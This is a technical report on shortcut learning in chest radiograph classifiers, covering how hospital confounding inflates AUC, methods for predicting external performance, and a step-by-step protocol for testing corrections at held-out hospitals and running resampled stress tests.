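Later detectors with better training data lost less accuracy at new sites. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* reports an internal AUC of 0.925 and external AUCs of 0.839 and 0.798. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a model trained on Henry Ford data. It scored 0.82 on later patients from the same hospitals and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside collections. These scores are close to the 0.80 that the Italian team reported in 2020,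 and they may be a better estimate of how well COVID-19 can be detected from a radiograph than the early scores of 0.99.

The Henry Ford model's AUC was stable, but at the fixed threshold its developers chose, it detected only 51% of cases in the internal test and between 45% and 52% in the external ones. A lower threshold would have detected more cases but also caused more false alarms.

Researchers have since worked on finding such problems before training starts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, published in 2025, presents a free tool, AutoQC, that summarises large collections of radiographs and picks out a subset for people to check. Its developers cite shortcut learning as a major reason the COVID-19 effort produced so few usable models, and note that adding more data doesn't necessarily help.

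## Why an ordinary test split cannot reveal the problem

Developers usually test a classifier on images they set aside at random before training. A random split gives the test set roughly the same mix of images as the training set. If pneumonia is common at hospital A and rare at hospital B in the training images, the same is true in the test images, and the markers, scanners and compression are the same too. A network that adds a little to the score of every image from hospital A therefore gains as much on the test as it did in training. The test can reveal that a network has memorised individual training images, but not that it relies on a shortcut that works in both sets.

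Splitting by patient prevents a network from scoring well just because it saw another image of the same person in training, but it does not remove the link between site and diagnosis. Zech and colleagues split by patient, and their jointly trained network still had a misleading AUC of 0.931.

Cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem either. Researchers divide the data into parts, called folds, and train several networks, testing each on a different fold. This shows how much the score varies with the choice of test patients. But as Ong Ly and colleagues point out, random folds all contain the same acquisition bias, so the scores can agree closely and all be too high.

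More test data from the same hospitals makes the performance estimate more precise, but the estimate still doesn't measure performance at new sites. The joint test set had 30,450 images, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.927 to 0.936. That interval applies only to further patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH, mixed in the same proportions. Starting with a better network doesn't remove the problem either. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) notes that foundation models need fewer training images and perform better overall, but can still learn shortcuts.

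### The AUC of a ranking by site alone

The AUC compares every sick patient with every healthy one, so it is possible to work out how much of it the site alone can supply. Suppose the data come from two sites, and the disease is more common at site A than at site B. Let p be the share of sick patients who come from A, and q the share of healthy patients who come from B. A program that looks only at the site gives everyone from A a high score and everyone from B a low one. There are four kinds of pairs:

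| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Share of all pairs | Result of ranking by site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | p(1 − q) | tie, counts as ½ |
| B | B | (1 − p)q | tie, counts as ½ |
| A | B | pq | always right |
| B | A | (1 − p)(1 − q) | always wrong |

Adding up the ties and the correct pairs gives

AUC = pq + ½p(1 − q) + ½(1 − p)q = (p + q)/2

If the disease is equally common at both sites, p + q = 1 and the AUC is 0.5. If confounding is complete, p, q and the AUC are all 1.

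The joint test set of Zech and colleagues had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. Their published accuracy figures imply that about 35.8% of the Mount Sinai test images had a pneumonia label, slightly more than in the full collection. The NIH rate was 1.2%. Roughly 3,000 of the 3,270 positive images therefore came from Mount Sinai, so p is about 0.92. Roughly 21,800 of the 27,200 negative images came from the NIH, so q is about 0.80. The formula gives an AUC of 0.86.

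The researchers got 0.861 when they ranked the actual test images by hospital. They added this check only after outside reviewers had seen the analysis. The check is easy to run because it needs only each patient's site and diagnosis, not the images.

### Where the pooled score of 0.931 came from

The same four kinds of pairs make up the AUC of any network. Writing AUC(A, B) for the AUC when the sick patients come from A and the healthy ones from B,

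pooled AUC = p(1 − q) · AUC(A, A) + (1 − p)q · AUC(B, B) + pq · AUC(A, B) + (1 − p)(1 − q) · AUC(B, A)

With Mount Sinai as A and the NIH as B, the weights are about 0.184, 0.064, 0.736 and 0.016. About a quarter of the pairs compare two patients from the same hospital. Nearly three-quarters compare a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient, the comparison where knowing the hospital helps most.

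The joint network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Pairs of patients from the same site contribute about 0.195 to the pooled AUC of 0.931, so pairs from different sites must contribute the remaining 0.736. Few of those pairs combine a sick NIH patient with a healthy Mount Sinai patient, so they barely affect the total. Whatever the network's AUC on them, its AUC for ranking sick Mount Sinai patients above healthy NIH patients must be between 0.98 and 1.00. This range is calculated from approximate counts, and the study does not report it.

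Learning which hospital has more pneumonia explains only part of the AUC near 0.99 on these pairs. The networks trained at a single hospital could not have learned that difference, yet their pooled AUCs of 0.862 (Mount Sinai) and 0.773 (NIH) imply about 0.90 and 0.80 on the same pairs. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, which may show in the images. But joint training raised the figure to about 0.99 while hardly changing the AUC within either hospital, as one would expect if the network had learned to raise its scores for Mount Sinai images.

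### Scoring each site separately

AUC should be reported within each site, because adding a constant to one hospital's scores can't change which of two patients from that hospital ranks higher. The joint network's AUC in Indiana was 0.815, and both of its within-site AUCs were closer to that figure than its pooled AUC was.

The rule also applies when one of the sites is external. Zech and colleagues scored the joint network on all three hospital systems together and got 0.934, slightly higher than the score without Indiana. The Indiana images were almost all negative, so they mostly added easy comparisons with Mount Sinai's sick patients. Anyone who saw only the combined score would have missed the drop in performance on the Indiana images.

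Within-site scores remove only the effect of shortcuts between sites. They can't reveal shortcuts within a hospital, such as a model's use of differences between images from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department. They are also less precise, particularly at a site with few sick patients.

When confounding is complete, no site has both sick and healthy patients, so within-site scores can't be calculated. The COVID-19 models in *JDCNet Uses Confidence Gated Privileged Modality Distillation* (2026) are a recent example. They were trained on positive radiographs from one release of BIMCV, a Spanish collection, and negative radiographs from another. None of the models did better than chance on 126 radiographs from an American collection. The paper lists the use of two releases as one possible cause but doesn't establish which cause was responsible.

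### Training on shuffled pixels

Ong Ly and colleagues proposed a way to look for shortcuts and estimate the external AUC using only the original dataset. They first train and test a network normally. They then reset it and train and test it again on images whose pixels they have randomly shuffled, using a new order for each pass through the training data. A shuffled radiograph has no visible heart, ribs or lungs, but it has the same number of dark and bright pixels as the original.

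If the second network beats chance, the overall mix of brightness predicts the diagnosis. The researchers assume that this link comes mainly from the equipment and will not hold elsewhere, so they subtract it:

estimated external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

They tried this on radiographs, CT scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), lung sounds and written discharge summaries. For ECGs they shuffled the time points within each lead, and for text they shuffled the words and letters. The table gives all the results. Some estimates differ by 0.01 from values calculated from the rounded figures.

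| Training data | External data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
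| Public COVID-19 radiographs | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung disease, diagnostic CT | Lung disease, radiotherapy CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs (PTB-XL) | ECGs (LUDB) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds (ICBHI) | Lung sounds (JUST) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries (MIMIC-III) | Discharge summaries, Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

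The COVID-19 result is the most useful. The network's internal AUC was 0.99, but a shuffled AUC of 0.80 shows that much of the task can be done without a view of the lungs. The normal network's AUC was 0.64 on patients in Toronto, close to the estimate. For MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the estimate was exact to two decimal places.

The method failed on the ECGs, where it predicted an AUC close to chance but the network reached 0.70. It also did worse than the internal score when the training data came from CheXpert. Its estimate was closer than the internal score to the network's actual performance in only three of the six rows with the large radiograph collections.

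Ong Ly and colleagues report an average error of −0.04, but overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that average. Ignoring direction, the estimates in the table differ from the external AUCs by about 0.05 on average, a large improvement on the internal scores, which differ by about 0.17. However, the external AUCs all lie between 0.58 and 0.77, so guessing 0.70 every time would have missed by only about 0.06 on average. Choosing 0.70 relies on hindsight, but eleven results this close together are not a hard test of a forecasting method.

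The table also includes models trained with a second hospital's data. When the researchers added NIH images to MIMIC-CXR, the internal AUC stayed at 0.85 and the external AUC on CheXpert fell from 0.73 to 0.69. When they added CheXpert images instead, the AUC on NIH images rose from 0.76 to 0.77. The researchers suggest that the network may first recognise which dataset an image comes from and then apply that dataset's shortcuts. They also cite a COVID-19 study across 20 hospitals whose model worked well at independent sites, so training on many hospitals may still help.

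### When subtracting the shuffled score is justified

Subtraction makes sense only if what the shuffled network learned is useless elsewhere. The researchers tested this on shuffled external data, where the shuffled networks' average AUC was 0.52. For the ECGs it was 0.60, so some of what that network learned was still useful on external data. One of the two ECG diagnoses was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often produces taller waves. Shuffling the time points keeps the height of every wave, so the shuffled network was probably using some real signs of disease.

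The same could happen with radiographs, because fluid in the lungs makes the image whiter. A score near chance on outside images doesn't rule this out, because a rule based on brightness may fail if the new hospital's images are brighter overall, even though it reflected the disease at the first hospital.

The formula also assumes that shuffling preserves the shortcuts, but shuffling destroys many of them, including the shape of a marker and the fine texture left by a scanner. Dack and Dai concluded that texture helps to reveal which collection a radiograph came from. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) found that shuffling individual pixels made it much harder for a network to tell collections of everyday images apart, but shuffling small intact blocks of pixels made hardly any difference. A dataset with a low shuffled AUC may therefore still contain shortcuts.

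The arithmetic is a further problem, because AUCs don't add up. Suppose a network combines two independent cues, each giving normally distributed scores with the same spread in sick and healthy patients. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the best combination of the cues satisfies

Φ⁻¹(combined AUC)² = Φ⁻¹(AUC of cue 1)² + Φ⁻¹(AUC of cue 2)²

If real signs of disease alone give an AUC of 0.70 and a shortcut alone gives 0.88, the two together give 0.90. Subtraction would then give 0.90 − 0.88 + 0.5 = 0.52, even though the real signs alone give 0.70. These figures match the ECG results, which doesn't prove that the ECG network worked this way, but the example shows that subtraction can remove far too much when the shuffled AUC is high.

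The same equation, applied to MIMIC-CXR, predicts an external AUC of 0.84, well above the actual 0.73 and 0.76. Subtraction may have done better there because two errors offset each other. It removes too much for the shortcuts that shuffling preserves and nothing for the ones that shuffling destroys. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel on another dataset.

Finally, the formula uses no data from the new hospital, so it gives the same estimate for every one. Rafferty and Rajan found that the loss depended more on the particular pair of datasets than on the network's design, and the formula can't account for differences between pairs. The shuffled AUC is better used as a warning about the training data than as a forecast for a particular site.

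### Newer ways to predict external performance

*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) also uses only data from the original source, but it ranks models instead of estimating their scores. It compares a model's outputs on pairs of images that should mean the same thing with its outputs on random pairs. A model ranks higher if its outputs vary with the content of the image and not with incidental differences. Across 44 chest radiograph models, the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by AUC on three other collections was 0.844 to 0.855 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). On a fourth collection, with a single diagnosis, it was 0.311, and it rose to 0.663 after the researchers matched the pairs by diagnosis. The method might miss a site shortcut if both images in a pair come from the same hospital, because a model that recognises the hospital would also give them similar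 outputs.

Another approach is to simulate the change. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares how a model performs on images altered to resemble those from another scanner and on real images from that scanner. On PadChest, the simulation correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall for every combination of model and scanner change. But PadChest comes from a single hospital, and moving to a new hospital usually changes more than the scanner.

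Most of the other methods need images from the new hospital but no diagnoses. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, sort a new hospital's images into groups by a model's predicted score. For each group, they train two small classifiers, one with all the group's images labelled healthy and the other with them all labelled sick. They add correctly labelled images of the opposite class from the original hospital to each classifier's training data. If one classifier does much better than the other on the original hospital's labelled data, the group probably consists mostly of one class, which suggests that the model separates sick from healthy patients well.

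They used this to rank six foundation models, each with a small classifier trained on top, for detecting pneumonia on PadChest. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.943 for all three training collections. Ranking by internal AUC did about as well, with correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829. The new method had a clearer advantage when few labelled test images were available. Each classifier learned from just one collection, so differences in prevalence between collections could not inflate its internal AUC. The result may not hold for models trained on pooled hospitals.

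Many methods for predicting a model's accuracy rely on its confidence. Shortcuts are difficult for these methods because a model that recognises the hospital can be confident and wrong. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues tested ten prediction methods, several of them based on confidence, on 1,444 models. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, the average rank correlation between the methods' scores and true accuracy was 0.19. On CheXpert it was −0.25, and six of the ten methods tended to rank the worse models higher. The CheXpert test used a difficult subgroup of patients, not a new hospital, but the researchers attribute such failures to misleading correlations in the training data, which also cause site shortcuts.

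Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the model's confidence separately for each diagnosis until it matches the model's performance on labelled internal images. They then use the adjusted values to estimate performance on unlabelled images from elsewhere. They tested the method on skin images from seven outside collections and on artificially altered photographs. On these tasks, the version that combines several confidence measures missed the true AUC by an average of 0.08. The Mount Sinai pneumonia network lost about that much AUC at the NIH, so an error of this size could hide the whole loss.

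The method also assumes that the new site has similar patients and uses the same definition of each diagnosis. Li and colleagues warn that estimates from unlabelled images may be inaccurate under some kinds of change. When the link between the model's confidence and its correctness may have changed, they recommend testing the model on a small labelled sample of images from the new site.

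## How to set up a test of a correction at a held-out hospital

Corrected and uncorrected models often differ by only a few hundredths of AUC at a held-out hospital, meaning one that contributed no training data. With a difference this small, a careless setup can hide a real improvement or produce a false one.

### How often researchers test externally, and how far scores fall

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies that reported both internal and external results. Of the 86 models, 70 (81%) performed worse on external data. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 models (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No study characteristic they examined was associated with the size of the drop. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 papers from 2015 to 2019, found 77 that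 allowed a comparison, and performance in those fell by an average of 6%.

A correction will usually improve the score at the held-out hospital by less than the gap between the internal and held-out scores, because part of that gap comes from the shortcut inflating the internal score. A useful test therefore has to detect quite small improvements.

Rates of external testing vary widely between fields. Among reviews from 2026, *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found external tests in 2 of 61 studies, *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* in 11 of 40, and *Artificial intelligence in spine care* in 53%. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found them in 40 of 213 studies, but most of those tested on another public benchmark rather than at new hospitals.

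In *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) found the highest share of studies with external tests, 69 of 91 published in 2025 (75.8%). Their search required terms such as "external validation", "generalizability" or "bias", so it favoured studies that had done such tests.

### Step 1: Choose hospitals that differ, and check for overlap

The held-out hospital should differ from the training hospitals in its scanners, image processing and how common the disease is. If it uses the same machines for the same kinds of patients, the shortcut may still work there, and the uncorrected model will look better than it should. Both sick and healthy patients need to come from that hospital over the same period, or the test will be confounded.

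Researchers often identify the scanner and view from the information stored with each image, which can be wrong. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* found that one standard text field named the view in only 56.5% of radiographs. In 2.9% of those, it would have labelled a side view as a frontal one. Researchers should therefore check the stored information against a sample of the images.

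Researchers should next check whether any test patients or images also appear in the training data. They can start by matching patient identifiers, but public collections often remove or replace these. Exact file comparison may miss images that were re-released with a new size or compression, so researchers also need to search for near-duplicates. The search should include any data used to pretrain the model. Yu and colleagues advise caution when a model does better on external data than on internal data, since leaked data or an unrepresentative test set could be the reason.

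Several images of one patient also provide less information than the same number of images from different patients. The AutoQC team randomly picked one radiograph per patient. This step and the team's inclusion criteria reduced 65,149 images to 21,862. A test can keep every image if its confidence intervals come from resampling whole patients.

### Step 2: Align the labels and the inclusion rules

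Both hospitals need the same written definition of the disease, including how to label a case when a radiologist mentions it only as a possibility. If the original labels came from different software, it is safest to have the same radiologists relabel the test images without seeing the models' scores. If that is too much work, they can relabel a random sample from each hospital and report how often the old labels were wrong.

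Inclusion rules cover age, view, department and image quality. Zech and colleagues found side views mixed in with frontal ones in the Mount Sinai and Indiana data, and the view labels were unreliable. They sorted 892 images by hand and trained networks to filter the rest. The networks correctly classified 187 of 190 test images from Mount Sinai and all 102 from Indiana.

A correction can exclude some patients from the test. For example, software that crops images to the lungs may fail on the sickest patients, and leaving them out of the corrected model's score would make its test easier. The corrected and uncorrected models should therefore both be scored on every eligible patient, with a rule fixed in advance for images the software cannot process.

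### Step 3: Fix the model, threshold and preprocessing first

Before anyone opens the external data, the researchers should save the final model, the threshold for a positive result and every preprocessing step. A held-out hospital can influence a model without supplying a single training image:

- Early stopping. Training produces a new version of the network after each pass through the data. Keeping the version that scores best at the held-out hospital fits the model to that hospital.
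- Hyperparameters. These are settings that developers choose, such as how strongly to penalise a network for encoding the site. Trying several values and reporting the one with the best external score has the same effect.
- Preprocessing statistics. Developers often rescale images using the average brightness of the whole dataset. If the held-out images are in that average, the model's inputs already reflect the new hospital.

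The last kind of leakage comes from unlabelled images from the new hospital, which some corrections use on purpose. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls this domain adaptation and distinguishes it from domain generalization, where no data from the new site are available. Adaptation is legitimate if every future hospital can supply such images, but researchers should report it as adaptation and test it on patients whose images they did not use to adapt the model.

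The remedy for the other two is a separate validation hospital, used only for choosing settings. With four hospitals, researchers might train on A and B, choose the settings on C, and test once on D. Tuning on new patients from A and B would also avoid leakage, but it would tend to select the weakest version of the correction, because using the shortcut raises the model's score at those hospitals.

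If researchers have too few hospitals to set one aside for choosing settings, they can use leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call it. For each setting, they train several models, leaving a different training hospital out of each. They score each model at the hospital left out of its training and average the scores. They then retrain on all the training hospitals with the best setting. They don't use the final test hospital in any of these steps.

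Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report results with settings chosen using the test domain, which they call "oracle" selection. They limited each method to 20 evaluations on that domain and did not allow early stopping based on it, but they still did not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark.

### Step 4: Give the uncorrected model the same chance

The comparison model should have the same training images, network design, starting parameters and image augmentation (random changes such as crops and flips during training) as the corrected model. It should also get the same amount of tuning, because a correction tried with 20 settings may beat an untuned baseline as a result of the tuning alone. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 randomly chosen settings for every method and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods on collections of photographs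 and digits.

Some corrections also change the amount of training data. If rebalancing discards half the training images, a third model trained on a random half would help separate the effect of balance from the effect of less data.

Both models are scored on the same patients, so the comparison must be paired. A patient with very faint pneumonia is likely to get a low score from both models, and a test set with many such patients lowers both AUCs. That shared bad luck largely cancels in the difference. If r is the correlation between the two AUCs across repeated samples of patients, then

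SE(difference)² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂

where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. An unpaired test sets r to zero and usually overstates the uncertainty. For the same reason, two overlapping confidence intervals do not show that the models perform equally well. Zech and colleagues used DeLong's test, which estimates the correlation from the patients' scores and has paired and unpaired versions. Another option is to redraw the patients at random many times, calculate both AUCs on each draw, and look at the spread of the differences.

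### How many sick patients the test needs

The Hanley-McNeil formula estimates the standard error of an AUC from the AUC itself, A, and the numbers of sick and healthy patients, n₁ and n₀:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random sick patients both score higher than one random healthy patient, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random sick patient scores higher than two random healthy patients.

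In Indiana, the jointly trained network of Zech and colleagues had an AUC of 0.815 with 39 positive and 3,768 negative images. That gives Q₁ = 0.688, Q₂ = 0.732 and

SE² = (0.15 + 0.89 + 255.0) / 146,952 = 0.00174

so the standard error is 0.042. The published confidence interval implies a slightly smaller one, about 0.036. With 400 positives and the same negatives, the formula gives 0.013.

The table shows the smallest improvement over 0.815 that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. That improvement is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. The correlations are illustrative, since the true correlation depends on how similar the two models are.

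| | 39 positives | 400 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one AUC | 0.042 | 0.013 |
| Detectable improvement, different patients for each model | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Detectable improvement, same patients, r = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| Detectable improvement, same patients, r = 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.023 |

Even a paired test with 39 positives would probably miss an improvement of 0.05, but a test with 400 positives could detect it. About half of the models that Yu and colleagues reviewed lost less than 0.05 in total.

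Adding negatives barely reduces the standard error of the AUC, which is 0.042 with 39 positives whether there are 390 negatives or 3,768. Finding 400 positives at Indiana's prevalence would take about 39,000 radiographs, but researchers could test on every positive and a random sample of the negatives. This leaves the expected AUC unchanged, though they would have to reweight the sample before checking predicted probabilities.

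The same arithmetic shows how much leakage can inflate a result. Suppose researchers try 20 settings of a correction, all exactly as good as the uncorrected model, and keep the one with the highest AUC at the held-out hospital. If r is 0.8 for every pair of models, the chosen setting's AUC there will be higher than the uncorrected model's by an average of about 0.035 with 39 positives and about 0.011 with 400.

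### Step 5: Repeat over random seeds and hospitals

A confidence interval from either method accounts only for chance in which patients are in the test. Training also involves chance, because a random seed sets the order of the images and any randomly chosen starting parameters. Researchers should therefore train both models several times, using the same seeds for each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, with new settings, starting parameters and data splits each time, so that the result would not depend on one lucky search for settings. They trained 45,900 networks across all their methods and datasets.

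Testing at several hospitals matters even more than testing many patients at one, because even a very large test at one hospital is weak evidence of how the correction will perform at another. In a leave-one-hospital-out rotation, each hospital is the test site once, and the others supply the training and validation data. Each turn must start from scratch, which includes recomputing the preprocessing statistics and choosing the settings again.

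A report should give the result for each hospital, as *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of evaluation methods for clinical AI, also recommends. An average gain of 0.02 across five hospitals could mean a gain of 0.02 at each, or 0.10 at one and nothing at the other four. Even if the correction helps at all five, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The test also requires independent results, and these are not independent because the training sets overlap.

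Researchers who change the correction after seeing the rotation results have used those hospitals for model selection, so it helps to keep one more hospital unused until the final test.

### Step 6: Report more than the AUC

For each held-out hospital, the report should give both models' AUCs and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. It should also give *sensitivity* (the share of sick patients the model flags) and *specificity* (the share of healthy patients it does not flag) at the threshold fixed in step 3.

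Zech and colleagues reset the threshold on each test set. This shows how many false alarms come with a given sensitivity, but a hospital installing the model would not have the labelled images needed to reset the threshold. Small samples also make the sensitivity estimate imprecise. In Indiana, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.865 to 0.999.

*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted and actual rates of disease. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% probability of disease, about 20% of them have it. A model can keep its AUC at a new hospital but give probabilities that are far too high, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. On a plot of actual against predicted rates, the slope should be 1. In the 2018 study, it was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at the NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai.

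Few studies check this. Sulaimanov and colleagues found that 28 of their 91 studies reported calibration, and only 21 did so on external patients.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Two checklists published in 2024 cover much of this protocol. In *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) ask authors to describe their external test or justify not having one. The 44-item checklist also covers how authors chose the final model and the size of the test set, and the level at which they separated the data, which should generally be the patient level. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word "validation" because it can mean either tuning or final testing, and prefer "internal testing" and "external testing".

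The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers medical prediction models in general. It defines test data as separate from any data used for training, tuning or model selection. Its 27 items include a justification of the sample size, how any thresholds were chosen, differences between the training and test settings, and variation in performance between hospitals.

Both are reporting checklists, so a study can comply with them and still have a weak design. Neither specifically requires the uncorrected model to be tuned as thoroughly as the corrected one. Studies also often omit checklist items. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) found that the median study, out of 421, reported 68% of the applicable items in the 2020 version. At least half the studies to which the items applied did not explain their sample size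 or report statistical uncertainty.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in 2025. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency expects developers to test performance across representative populations and to monitor it after release. In an agenda, the FDA placed the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority guidance. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before and after they reach the market.

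Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to read 1,227 public FDA summaries of authorised AI devices. The share that mentioned testing at several sites rose from 20% to over 50%, while the share with prospective tests, which follow patients forward from the start of the study, stayed near 10%. Some of the sites in a multi-site test may also have supplied training data, so such a test is not necessarily external.

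## How to run a resampled stress test

Researchers can't tell from a low score at a new hospital which of the hospital's differences caused it. In a *resampled stress test*, they use images they already have and change only how strongly the site predicts the diagnosis. They drop or resample cases until the disease is equally common at every site, or much more common at one of them. If the model's score changes with the strength of this link, the model is probably using the site to predict the diagnosis.

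Researchers can resample the training set or the test set. Resampling the training set shows whether a type of model learns the shortcut when the data contain it, but requires training a new model for each strength of the link between site and diagnosis. Resampling the test set shows whether one finished model depends on the site. It requires no training, so a hospital can do it with a model it has bought.

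### Dropping cases to change a hospital's prevalence

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, give a rule for dropping cases at random. Suppose a hospital's prevalence is τ and the researchers want μ. If τ is higher than μ, they keep every healthy patient and keep each sick patient with probability

k = (1 − τ)/τ · μ/(1 − μ)

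The first fraction is the number of healthy patients per sick patient in the data, and the second is the researchers' target number of sick patients per healthy patient. If τ is lower than μ, they keep every sick patient and keep each healthy one with probability 1/k.

Lowering the prevalence at Mount Sinai from 34.2% to 5% requires keeping about 10% of its positive images (k = 1.92 × 0.0526 = 0.101). The NIH prevalence has to rise from 1.2% to 5%, which requires keeping about 23% of the negative images.

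| | Positive images before | Positive images after | Negative images before | Negative images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | about 1,470 | 27,881 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 1,353 | 110,767 | about 25,700 |

Balancing the two hospitals at 5% positive images discards 82% of the positive images and 63% of all images. A target of 34.2% would keep every positive image but leave fewer than 4,000 images from the NIH. Drawing the rare cases repeatedly avoids discarding the others, but it adds no new patients.

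Dropping cases also changes each group's share of the data. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues skewed intensive care data by sex in this way, and one region ended up with 82.8% men. Researchers who want to change only the link should therefore keep the number of patients from each site, the overall prevalence and the size of the set constant.

### Five training sets with different links

Zech and colleagues ran a resampled stress test in their 2018 study. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients each, with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Every cohort had 1,000 patients with pneumonia (5%), and only the split of those patients between the hospitals changed. The sampling also made pneumonia equally common in men and women.

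They trained a network on each cohort, then tested it on new patients from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images. The site-only AUCs in the table equal (p + q)/2. In the last cohort, for example, 990 of the 1,000 sick patients came from Mount Sinai and 9,990 of the 19,000 healthy ones from the NIH, which gives 0.76. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Site-only AUC | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
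|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |

The internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell as the link grew stronger in either direction. The network with the highest internal AUC had the lowest AUC in Indiana.

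The two cohorts with most of their pneumonia at the NIH give more convincing evidence of a shortcut. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, so ranking its sick patients above healthy NIH patients is fairly easy even without one. Ranking sick NIH patients above healthy Mount Sinai patients should be harder. Yet the internal AUC also rose, to 0.849, when nearly all the sick patients came from the NIH, which is hard to explain unless the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

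The evidence from Indiana is weaker. All four skewed cohorts scored below the balanced one, but the confidence intervals overlap because Indiana had only 39 positive images. Even in a paired comparison, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two AUCs, the drop from 0.732 to 0.641 would be borderline statistically significant.

The balanced cohort is useful for comparison, but it did not produce the best detector. Zech and colleagues also trained a network on all the data from both hospitals, roughly eight times as many images, and it reached an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana despite the shortcut. The resampled cohorts also understate the problem in the original data. With equal numbers from each hospital and a prevalence of 5%, the site-only AUC can't exceed 0.76, whereas it was 0.861 in the original pooled test set.

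### Keeping the images the same

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tested the most extreme link between a patient trait and a diagnosis. They had radiographs of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure and trained networks to diagnose heart failure. In the skewed training sets, a trait such as sex matched the diagnosis perfectly, but the 111 test patients showed no such link. The AUC on these patients was 0.66 after training on data skewed by sex and 0.81 after training on a similar number of unskewed images.

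The same experiment on pneumonia lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 on CheXpert. Skewing by age, body mass index, race, insurance or marital status also reduced performance. Skewing by whether patients had a pacemaker did not, though few patients had one and the result was imprecise.

Jabbour and colleagues point out that changing the strength of the link by resampling also changes which patients are in the training set, so a change in the score may come from the patients instead of the link. To avoid this, they also created an artificial shortcut by smoothing every image with one of two filters, chosen based on the diagnosis. They could then change the link without adding or removing images.

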